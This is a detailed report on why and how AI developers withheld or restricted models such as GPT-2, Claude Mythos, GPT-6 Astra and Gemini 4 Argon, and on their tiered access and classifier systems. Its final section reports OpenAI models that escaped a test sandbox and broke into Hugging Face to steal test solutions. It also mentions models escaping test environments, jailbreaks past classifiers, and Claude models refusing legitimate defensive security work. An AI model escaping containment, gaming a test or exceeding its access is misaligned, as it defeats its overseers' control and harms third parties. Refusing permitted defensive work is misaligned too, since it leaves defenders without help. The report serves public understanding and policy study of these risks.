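DeepMind withheld AlphaFold 3 for six months, mainly to protect a business. Other developers have withheld models because they feared misuse, mostly in 2026. Anthropic at first kept a whole model from the public, while OpenAI and Google made special versions for security teams. By autumn 2026, all three companies were selling their best models to any customer and reserving the strongest hacking abilities for vetted users.

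### GPT-2 and the copied voices

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a version about a twelfth of that size. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam. Over the following months it released two larger versions and shared the full model with a few research groups that studied misuse and detection. It published the full weights on 5 November.

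Research on GPT-2 produced mixed results. A group at Cornell University found that readers considered the full model's articles only slightly more credible than those from a version half its size. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that people could retrain GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought was too low to rely on the detector alone. OpenAI had also seen no strong evidence of misuse.

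Withholding the full version of GPT-2 delayed public access to a model of that size by about six months. In August 2019, before OpenAI released the full version, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The misuse that OpenAI feared came later, with better models such as the one a French advertising agency used for its fake news sites.

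Other voice-cloning tools were already available when OpenAI and Microsoft restricted theirs. On 29 March 2024 OpenAI described Voice Engine, which imitates a speaker from a 15-second recording. The company was worried about impersonation, especially in a year of major elections, and gave the model only to a small group of partners. One of them used it to recreate the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech, from a recording she had made for a school project. A year later Voice Engine was still a limited preview. Microsoft went further with VALL-E 2, which it described in June 2024 and judged to be as good as a human speaker. It kept the model as a research project and had no plans to offer it to the public.

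Anyone could already buy a similar product. The start-up ElevenLabs had sold voice cloning since 2023, and in January 2024 someone used its software to phone New Hampshire voters in a fake of President Biden's voice and tell them not to vote in the primary. In 2025 the American organisation Consumer Reports tested six cloning products and found that four had no effective way to check that the speaker had agreed to the cloning.

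A company that considered only counterfactual uplift might have released Voice Engine, since an impersonator gained little from one more tool. But OpenAI could reasonably refuse to have its own product used for fraud, and a better clone from a shorter recording does give impersonators some extra help. Its most useful step was probably advising banks, when it announced the model, to stop using customers' voices to identify them, because that protects people whichever company's software an impersonator uses.

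### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced and withheld Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Desmarais reports in *OpenAI unveils cybersecurity model with limited rollout days after Anthropic’s model* that a data leak in late March had already revealed a new model that Anthropic's engineers warned posed "unprecedented cybersecurity risks".

*Project Glasswing* (2026) explains why Anthropic withheld the model. Anthropic believed it could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the video software FFmpeg, had gone undetected for 16 years in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times. The model had also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary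 user's access into complete control of the machine.

Anthropic also expected other developers, perhaps less careful ones, to have similar models before long, so it didn't simply keep Mythos Preview private. Since others probably could build such a model, defenders needed to find and repair those flaws first. If nobody else could have built one, keeping Mythos Preview private would have left most of the flaws undiscovered and fairly harmless.

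Outsiders had to take much of this on trust, since Anthropic gave technical details only of flaws that the software's makers had already repaired. The independent developer Simon Willison checked one example, a flaw that let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine over the network. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) traced the repair to a change in OpenBSD's public records, dated 25 March, in code about 27 years old. He remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to attract attention, but he thought the caution was justified in this case.

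Willison also quoted maintainers of Linux and curl, who had recently begun receiving many good AI-written security reports, where earlier ones had been obvious rubbish. Hardly anyone outside Anthropic and its partners had Mythos Preview then, so most of the good reports presumably came from models already on sale. They support Anthropic's claim that AI was changing security, but also suggest that the change was under way whether or not Anthropic released the model.

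Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. On 2 June it added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic also said then that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. With only about 200 partners, the programme could protect widely shared software but not most of the people who run it.

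In April, Anthropic said that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but that it wanted to offer models of the same class once it had safeguards to block their most dangerous output. It planned to try those safeguards first on a less dangerous model in its Opus series. On 9 June, 63 days after the announcement, it released Fable 5, having judged the safeguards robust enough.

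The tests behind that judgment were fairly good. With its classifiers set to block requests, Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking, although nobody was trying to evade the classifiers in those tests. An outside partner then sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and avoiding detection, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and it complied with none of them. The long search for a universal jailbreak described earlier was a harder test, because single requests and known jailbreaks are the easiest to defend against. Together these tests make Fable 5 the best example of a wait that ended because safeguards had improved. Commercial pressure may have helped, as may the fact that anyone could already use GPT-5.5, though Anthropic gave neither as a reason.

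The figure of 63 days needs two qualifications. A government order interrupted access to Fable 5 within days of its release. More importantly, the release did not give the public access to the model's hacking ability, and in November Anthropic was still offering Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations.

During the restricted period, Anthropic and its partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws by 22 May. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), progress now depended on how fast people could check, report and repair the flaws, because finding them had become comparatively easy. A company that withholds a model to give defenders time therefore has to decide how long they need based on the speed of repairs, which a better model may increase only a little.

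### Versions made for defenders

A week after Mythos Preview, OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive version of its public GPT-5.4. Desmarais reports that it also had new abilities for advanced work, such as analysing a compiled program for malware and flaws without its source code. OpenAI limited it to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers because it was more permissive. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on similar terms.

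OpenAI and Anthropic both ended up offering a model with more safeguards to the public and one with fewer to approved users. Anthropic began with a restricted model and later added safeguards so that it could release it publicly, while OpenAI began with a public model and removed some safeguards for people it trusted. OpenAI's customers therefore never had to wait for the general model, and most of them lost nothing when the Cyber version appeared.

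OpenAI's Cyber version is meant to answer questions that the public version refuses. It would have no purpose if everyone had it, so it makes little sense to ask when OpenAI will end the restriction. OpenAI could still admit more people to the Cyber version, or make the public model more helpful as its safeguards become more precise.

Google's first model of this kind was Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a small, cheap, specialised model that Google had trained further to find, confirm and repair flaws. In *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber*, published on 21 July 2026, Popa and Flynn (2026) said that Google was restricting the model because it was dual-use. Governments and trusted partners would get it through CodeMender, Google's tool for repairing code, to give them a head start over attackers. Google offered the public CodeMender's basic abilities with its ordinary Gemini models.

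Restricting the Cyber model probably deprived the public of little help in finding flaws. Google ran it, the ordinary Gemini 3.5 Flash and the older Claude Opus 4.6 the same number of times on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The Cyber model found 55 distinct flaws, the ordinary one found 47 and Opus 4.6 found 36. However, both of the others missed ten of the flaws that the Cyber model found. The Cyber model's ability to attack is a better reason to restrict it. In two hours on Google's own systems, it found flaws that would let an intruder run programs remotely, as well as a memory flaw in a sensitive service. It then wrote an exploit that worked every time and defeated two standard protections.

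Google wanted to compare its model with newer rivals at finding flaws in changes to Chrome's code, but the safeguards in versions of Claude after Opus 4.6 led them to refuse. This was clearly legitimate security research, since Google was testing its own browser.

Google kept the restriction but gave more users access. In early September it opened the Fairwind Program, which *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) describes as limited access for governments and trusted partners. The programme started with a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. By the end of the month, a general model, Gemini 4 Argon, had outperformed it at finding and demonstrating flaws in a test by the security company Wiz. So a specialised model may be worth withholding for only a few months before the company has to decide whether to withhold its main product too.

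### GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability

OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra after an accident with other models. In July 2026, some models it was testing planned and carried out an attack on Hugging Face without human direction. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reports that OpenAI didn't find out until a week later. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's best public model, and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards for the test and believes they would have prevented the attack.

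Astra took no part, but OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and delayed Astra's release. In August it told Axios that the new model might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached that level and announced that the public would get the model without its most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI was concerned that users would use Astra to harm others and that Astra would take unauthorised actions on its own. Vetting customers addresses much of the first risk but very little of the second.

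OpenAI gave the full abilities to a small group of "alpha testers", including the United States government and some companies from its trusted-access programme that protect critical infrastructure. It would not name the companies. Everyone else waited until later in September for the general model, and a spokesperson described the delay only as "a certain number of weeks". OpenAI has set no date for releasing the restricted abilities more widely. It plans to watch how the testers use them and to admit more users when it is confident that the model can help defenders with less risk of misuse.

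OpenAI's evidence for releasing the rest of the model included a cyber test in which Astra refused 91.5% of inappropriate requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but refusals alone would be a poor defence. If an attacker tried ten phrasings of a request, and each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that refuses one phrasing will often refuse the next. Still, this refusal rate is low enough to explain why OpenAI also monitors what people do and can stop a task midway.

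OpenAI warned that this monitoring might slow or stop legitimate tasks, even ones unrelated to security. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review a flagged action and continue, but when software uses Astra through the programming interface, a flagged action stops the task.

Hugging Face had already met the same problem while responding to the July attack. It tried to use Anthropic's models, which refused to help, so it turned to an open-weight Chinese model. This is only one incident, but it shows that a company's safeguards can delay defenders during an attack and drive careful customers towards models that no provider monitors.

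OpenAI also has a financial interest in who gets these abilities. Forlini reports that the company regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. A restricted ability is easier to sell at a premium than one included in every subscription. The danger is still real, since in testing Astra found two unknown flaws and used them in a single attack. But the financial interest is a reason to want outside confirmation when a company decides how long a restriction should last.

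### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its strongest general model, on 30 September 2026. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) presented it as a model for programming, office work and cyber defence that would be "rolling out soon". At first, only Google's staff and members of the Fairwind Program could use it. *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026) puts the membership at more than 650 organisations, including the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. These users got a version without cyber safeguards.

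Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, said that releasing such abilities safely "requires a phased approach". Google was still strengthening its safeguards against cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Zorz (2026) adds in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* that the company was adjusting the safeguards with early testers' help and taking part in the American government's voluntary process for seeing models before release.

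Google released Gemini 4 Argon generally 13 days later, on 13 October. It confirmed the release in a second post by Kavukcuoglu (2026), also called *Gemini 4 Argon*, with the page title "Gemini 4 Argon is now available for everyone". Access required payment, however. *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here, and it's not just for coders* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that in Google's apps the model went to subscribers of the AI Pro and Ultra plans. Developers could buy access through the programming interface.

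Google's September announcement of Argon looks more like an ordinary staged launch, in which security teams got access first, than a repeat of Anthropic's decision on Mythos. Google had already published a price and the order in which customers would get the model. Thousands of its employees were using Argon, and its main rivals already had comparable models on sale. In April, Anthropic had no release date for Mythos and lacked the safeguards it needed. Reporters still treated the two cases as alike, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* compared the announcement directly with Anthropic's caution.

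It is hard to tell whether the safeguards improved during those 13 days. Google's results at release, reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026), were good, but there are no equivalent measurements from September to compare them with. Outside testers seeking dangerous biological help obtained it on fewer than 1% of the sub-tasks they tried. On a test of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, 0.7% of attacks succeeded. Google also had a commercial reason to hurry. A Reuters report in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes Google as trying to regain ground on OpenAI and Anthropic after months of delays.

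The public version came with cyber safeguards that the Fairwind version lacked, so defenders' head start in cyber capabilities, which mattered most, lasted longer than thirteen days. Thirteen days alone would be very little time to repair software. On the day of the general release, Google said it was adding hundreds of partners to the programme.

### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones. He said the reason was that its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause had already delayed some launches.

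In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei sets out two measures. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It has also paused general release until the classifiers are good enough. Johnson describes the pause as a six-week delay, but that period applies only to training. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also reports a pause meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development.

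The public kept access to models already released, including Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier. A pause on general release does not prevent the company from giving a newer model to vetted users. But Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. That limit was stricter than Project Glasswing, in which outside partners received the model on the first day.

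The limit on staff use makes sense if the danger comes partly from the model itself. Johnson notes that over the summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others escaped from test environments, and some broke into real systems while pursuing a task. A well-meaning employee can set off such an accident as easily as a customer can. Checking people's identities therefore won't help much, and a company worried about these accidents has to restrict the model's own access to computers and networks.

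Anthropic said in June that its safeguards were robust enough, but found in November that they did not meet the standard for stronger models. This suggests that a company can't solve the safeguard problem once and then release models freely. Each large gain in capability may bring another wait, and its length will depend on whether classifiers improve as fast as the models they guard.

### Withholding a discovery

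A company can also withhold something that a model has found. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced on 5 December 2026 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models in the preceding months, had separately found that some of the cryptography used online is weaker than people had thought. These weaknesses come from the underlying mathematics, so they were there all along.

Anthropic and OpenAI told the American government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. The remedy is to move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of standards designed to resist quantum computers. These standards use different mathematics that does not have the same weaknesses. Both companies now intend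 to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

A company keeps more control when it shares access to a model than when it shares a discovery. Anthropic can monitor a partner's use of Mythos, block some requests and close the account. It can do none of this once it has told the partner how to break a code, and the partner can repeat the secret to anyone. Publishing a discovery gives up control just as releasing a model's weights does, and a discovery is much smaller and easier to pass on.

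Security researchers have long told the maker of a faulty program about a flaw first and the public only after the repair. AI companies follow the same practice with ordinary flaws. For many of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found by April, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a document. The hash doesn't reveal the document, but once the flaw has been repaired, Anthropic can publish the document and anyone can confirm that it existed in April. OpenAI reported Astra's two unknown flaws to the people who maintain the software. Google did not name the hospital software in which Argon found a critical flaw that exposed patients' data.

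The cryptographic findings fit this practice less well. The maintainers of a faulty program need the details of the flaw to repair it, but a bank can adopt the new standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. Keeping the method secret therefore harms defenders less than it would with a software flaw, though they can't judge for themselves how urgent the change is or use the actual weakness to decide which systems to move first.

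No single repair would make publication safe. Thousands of organisations have to change their systems, and many will take longer than Anthropic and OpenAI. New standards also won't protect old encrypted messages that somebody has already saved. If the weaknesses would help to decrypt those messages, the method could remain harmful for years after everyone has switched to the new standards.

The statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If she is right, secrecy won't stop them for long either. The announcement may even help them a little, because a research group is more willing to spend money on a search when it knows two others have succeeded. Anthropic and OpenAI evidently decided that a public warning was worth this risk. They were probably right, because the remedy depends on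 persuading so many organisations to act.

Besides restricting the discovery, the two companies are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The safeguards will cover the models their own staff use as well as those they sell. This will be awkward for cryptographers, who test systems by trying to break them. As the companies point out, people trust a cryptographic system because many experts have tried to break it and failed.

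### Why some waits ended

The table gives the dates of the decisions about models. The last column describes each model's status on 5 December 2026, except for the two voice models.

| What the company withheld | Start | First general release | Days between | What stayed restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | 5 November 2019 (full weights) | 264 | Nothing |
| Voice Engine | 29 March 2024 | None in the first year | – | The whole model |
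| VALL-E 2 | June 2024 | None planned | – | The whole model |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 9 June 2026 (its successor, Fable 5) | 63 | Advanced abilities in cybersecurity and biology |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-5.5-Cyber | From mid-April 2026 | None; the ordinary versions are public | – | The versions with fewer refusals |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | 21 July 2026 | None; ordinary Flash models are public | – | The whole specialised model |
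| GPT-6 Astra | August 2026 | September 2026 | A few weeks | The most advanced cyber abilities |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 | 13 October 2026 | 13 | The version without cyber safeguards |
| Anthropic's new frontier models | Announced 30 November 2026 | None yet | – | The whole models |

The waits for general models have fallen from 264 days to 63 and then 13. This doesn't show that companies have become less careful, because a company needs less time before releasing a model if it releases less of it and can still withdraw it. OpenAI ended GPT-2's wait by publishing the weights, which it could never take back. The 2026 releases were hosted services with classifiers, and the companies kept the most dangerous abilities out of them.

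Improved safeguards led to the delayed release of Fable 5 and were at least part of the reason for Astra's, which OpenAI had trained to refuse more requests and monitored more closely. Each company set its own standard and decided when it had met it. Improved safeguards may also explain Argon's release, but Google's figures don't show what changed between September and October.

GPT-2 is the clearest case of a withheld model being released because others had caught up. Two graduates had already copied it, which removed most of the benefit of waiting. OpenAI had always intended a staged release, and the lack of observed misuse also contributed to the decision, but the safeguards had hardly improved. The tool for detecting its output was imperfect, and nobody had to use it.

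Companies sometimes withhold a model even when a similar one is already available. ElevenLabs was selling voice clones before OpenAI announced Voice Engine, and OpenAI still held its model back. A company may do this because it doesn't want to be responsible for the harm, even if the harm will happen anyway. That motive is respectable, but such a restriction protects the public less than one that attackers can't get around.

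The main restrictions still in place are on cyber abilities. Better safeguards may never end them completely, because classifiers still can't identify who is making a request. If the restrictions do end, it will probably be because defenders have repaired enough software to make these abilities less dangerous, or because another developer has released them with weaker safeguards.

On 2 June, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. The six-month mark passed in December 2026. If a company does release such a model without safeguards, withholding models of the same ability will do little to stop skilled attackers, though it may still stop casual ones. Anthropic will then have to choose whether to release the ability, as OpenAI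 did with GPT-2, keep withholding it, as OpenAI did with Voice Engine, or restrict only its newest and strongest abilities and release the older ones.

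## How does restricted access work?

A company can try to keep an ability from attackers by using classifiers to check requests to its public models, or by vetting the people who want access. The leading companies do both, applying strict classifiers by default and relaxing them for users who have passed the vetting.

### What happens to a risky request

Suppose someone asks Claude Fable 5 to write an exploit for a flaw in a web server. Classifiers inspect the request and stop Fable from responding. Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, takes over automatically, and the user sees a notice of the switch. Anthropic considers this much better for the user than a plain refusal, because Opus 4.8 can still do much of the harmless work that the classifiers catch by mistake. But Opus 4.8 also has its own safeguards, so it may refuse to write the exploit too.

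Besides exploits, the cyber classifiers cover other stages of an attack, such as scouting a network or moving from one machine to the next, because the model can carry out many of them itself. In biology, Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about weapons. For Fable 5, it extended the block to most of biology and chemistry, partly because it was concerned about skilled attackers and partly because its models had become better at real scientific work.

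The redirections affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but some users must have seen far more of them than others. An accountant might never be redirected, while a biologist at launch would have been redirected all day. The redirections can also affect programmers. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Anthropic reported scores of 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. The two are the same model, so the safeguards presumably account for most of the difference.

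In another test, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 400 turns to get each model to do a simple hacking task, and let it start again whenever a safeguard blocked it. Fable 5 resisted better than the company's earlier public models. Anthropic had not yet seen a jailbreak succeed on more complex and realistic tasks.

Within days of the release, a jailbreak nevertheless led the American government to impose the export controls that interrupted access. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with an additional classifier, which blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). The jailbreak shows that more than 1,000 hours of outside testing can miss something important, and that a company needs to be able to repair its safeguards after release. It doesn't contradict the earlier results, because a jailbreak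 doesn't have to work on almost every request to be serious.

### Keeping records for 30 days

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, meant to catch attacks spread over many requests, also covered traffic through other companies' cloud services. The company promised to log each time a person looked at the data, to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases, and not to train new models on it. The records also help the company find harmless requests that its classifiers blocked.

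Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is the alternative for businesses that want to keep the data in their own cloud. Anthropic developed it with more than 100 customers and planned to introduce it in phases from the autumn. By default, the customer's own staff do any human review.

This arrangement should work well for a bank that wants to catch a dishonest employee. It is weaker when the customer itself is the attacker, because the people who made the suspicious records would also review them. Automated checks could still raise an alarm, but much depends on which customers Anthropic accepts.

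### Narrower blocks on Fable 5.2

Anthropic has narrowed its blocks with each update. In September it began letting Fable 5.1 search for software flaws, but it still redirected requests to write exploits, scan compiled programs, or carry out penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could expect the cyber safeguards to intervene about 60% less often per session than on Fable 5.

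Fable 5.2 followed in November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports about 55% fewer blocks than on Fable 5.1 in early testing, with about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. If this cybersecurity reduction and the earlier one from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 applied to the same work, Fable 5.2 would intervene in that work about 16% as often as Fable 5 did (0.4 × 0.4). This is a rough estimate because Anthropic measured the second reduction across a wider range of products. Most biology research still goes to another model, now the newer Claude Opus 5, and cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8.

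Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on Fable 5.1. The number of blocks can't confirm this, because it falls both when a classifier makes fewer mistakes and when it lets more attackers through. Part of September's reduction in blocks also came from Anthropic's decision to allow the search for flaws.

Mythos 5.2 is the same model for approved users, but some other customers can use it indirectly. Anthropic offers it to Enterprise plan customers inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws, suggests repairs for a person to review and tracks whether anyone has made them. Anthropic announced the first version of this arrangement in August in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. The arrangement restricts the task more than the person, since customers get the model's findings but cannot freely instruct it.

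### Applying for access at OpenAI

OpenAI began its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, as a pilot in February 2026. By May the company had three levels of access to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out:

- **GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards**, for everyone.
- **GPT-5.5 with trusted access**, for verified defenders. It refuses less often when they review code, analyse malware, rank flaws by urgency or check that a repair works.
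- **GPT-5.5-Cyber**, for a smaller group with stronger verification, who test defences by attacking them. OpenAI trained this version mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more capable.

OpenAI illustrates the levels of access with a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. When a user asked for a working exploit, the standard model declined and offered safer help, such as a program that checks whether a system runs the faulty version. With trusted access, the model wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, but declined to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber did run it, and broke into a test service.

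A model usually can't identify a website's owner, so at the highest level of access OpenAI has to rely heavily on its knowledge of the customer, the agreed scope of the work and its monitoring. Safeguards still stop verified defenders from using the model to steal passwords, deploy malware, hide inside a system or attack other people's systems.

In August OpenAI reorganised the programme under the name Daybreak. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, gives approved defenders the company's general models with fewer refusals. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained for cybersecurity.

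An individual can apply only for Blue. Under OpenAI's published rules for its GPT-6 models, the applicant must be at least 18, have a paid plan and register two secure ways of signing in. One must be a physical security key, a small device needed to log in. OpenAI then turns off sign-in by password or text message and checks the applicant's identity. It may also ask what work the applicant does and which systems it involves. Neither passing these checks nor having a commercial contract guarantees approval.

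The security key protects against account theft, which an identity check can't prevent. The hacker who attacked European political parties used access keys stolen from paying Claude customers, and a thief who took over an approved account would get a model with fewer refusals. Existing individual users had until 1 October to meet the new requirements. Organisations have their own procedures.

After a company is approved, an administrator must still choose which employees or projects may use Daybreak, and for newer models the user must also enable it for each request. This limits the damage from a mistake or a stolen account, because most of an approved company's work continues under the standard safeguards.

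The table shows what each tier unlocks on the main models as of late 2026.

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
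| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

Blue users must therefore choose between OpenAI's strongest models, with the same safeguards that apply to the public, and a weaker model that refuses fewer requests. OpenAI says it is working on reducing Astra's refusals for Blue users.

Even on an older model, Blue gave little help with the most sensitive work. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 with requests about advanced tasks such as combining several exploits or getting past a login. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the standard version answered 1.5% of them, the Blue version 2% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95%. Blue removes the separate cyber guardrails around the model, so the small difference between the first two suggests that the model refuses most of these requests because of its training. The test is weak evidence of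 how well Blue handles the everyday defensive work it is meant for. But it shows that the Red tier relies heavily on vetting, because the model there answers almost all of these requests.

### How the three companies' programmes compare

Anthropic and Google offer similar terms to their approved users. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access, introduced on 6 October. A Japanese report, *Anthropic、Cyber Verification Programを拡張* (三村, 2026), names them as Defense, Red Team and Specialized. All three include Mythos 5.1 as well as the cheaper Opus and Sonnet models, so teams apply for the level that suits their work rather than to get a better model. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) points out that security specialists accept closer monitoring in return for fewer filters.

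Google leaves more of the supervision to its partners. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* says the company runs background checks on applicants' security history and ethical record. Approved organisations may give access only to their own cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing staff, and must keep track of what those staff do. The staff may simulate attacks, take programs apart to see how they work and analyse malware, but only for defence or academic research.

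| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Security teams and life scientists, through separate programmes | Individuals for Blue, businesses for Blue or Red | Google Cloud customers, with priority for governments and essential services |
| Numbers | About 200 partners in Project Glasswing by June | Hoped in April to verify thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams | More than 650 organisations in September, with hundreds more joining from October |
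| Monitoring | By Anthropic, with 30-day records when Mythos 5 launched | By OpenAI; approval does not include an exemption from data retention | Partners must track their own employees' use |
| Withdrawal | Suspended Mythos 5 for all users in June | People who lose access can reapply, with no guarantee | Google hosts the model, so it can cut off a partner |

The numbers are hard to compare because OpenAI's figure is an old target, Anthropic's leaves out everyone admitted through the newer verification programmes, and an organisation may have one user or hundreds. Still, OpenAI's programme is clearly the easiest for someone working alone to enter, at least at the lower tier.

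Anthropic relaxes only the safeguards that affect a life scientist's own field, so a biologist who misuses Mythos or loses control of an account exposes only one dangerous ability. OpenAI's equivalent for biology is access to GPT-Rosalind.

Approved users generally can't pass their access on. Google forbids partners to share or resell it, and OpenAI forbids ordinary Daybreak members to build the models into products for their own customers. But OpenAI has made an exception for selected companies, including IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike, which can use the models in their security products and services. This lets many organisations that would never apply for access benefit from the models. It also means OpenAI relies on these companies to supervise customers it hasn't vetted.

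### Admitting an attacker or refusing a defender

Vetting can go wrong by admitting an attacker or by refusing a defender. A company can reduce either error by accepting more of the other, but it needs better information about applicants to reduce both.

A stricter check admits fewer attackers but refuses more defenders. In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 applicants, 9,980 are defenders and 20 are attackers. A lenient check that refuses 5% of the defenders and admits 30% of the attackers would turn away 499 defenders and let in 6 attackers. A strict check that refuses 30% of the defenders and admits 5% of the attackers would turn away 2,994 defenders and let in 1 attacker. The strict check would keep out 5 more attackers but refuse 2,495 more defenders, or 499 for each additional attacker kept out.

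The strict check is therefore worthwhile only if an attacker with access would do more harm than 499 refused defenders would have prevented. That may well be true of a model that can break into hospitals unaided, but it is very unlikely to be true of one that explains how to read a malware report. This is the best argument for several tiers, since a single standard would be too strict for ordinary defensive work or too lenient for exploits.

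Classifiers, which screen requests rather than people, make the same two errors, but these do less harm. An engineer whose request goes to Opus 4.8 gets a weaker answer but can keep working, whereas a rejected applicant may have no access to the capability for months.

Commey recommends measuring the two effects of safeguards separately. His model of open-weight release uses one number for the share of casual misuse that safeguards deter and another for the share of defensive value that they destroy. Companies could do the same for hosted models by publishing, for each classifier, the share of harmless requests it stops and the share of harmful requests it misses, both measured on the same version. This would be more informative than the figure Anthropic already publishes, which is how much its blocks have fallen.

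### When the wrong person gets access

Attackers have good reason to want an approved account. In the cases described earlier, people used stolen keys or bought access from resellers to get general access to Claude. The same methods could work against a restricted model if its users were careless. In August OpenAI was already planning stronger measures to keep unauthorised users out of Daybreak, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program*, though this doesn't show that anybody had got in. A lack of reported break-ins wouldn't prove that the vetting works either, because an attacker with an approved account and a plausible job might never attract attention.

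Losing an account can be as serious for an honest user as for an attacker. OpenAI has asked some Blue users to verify themselves again after a problem with their access, and warns that reapplying may not restore it. A security team that depends on a restricted model therefore needs another way to do its work.

Vetting also did not protect against OpenAI's accident in July 2026, and the safeguards on public models then hindered the company that was attacked.

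### The attack on Hugging Face

The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test made up of hacking problems. Their usual safeguards were off so that OpenAI could measure their full hacking ability. The test environment gave them no direct internet access, only a service for installing software packages. OpenAI (2026) explains that the models used a previously unknown flaw in that service to escape the environment, then reached the internet through the company's research network. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test solutions, broke into its systems and took them from its production database.

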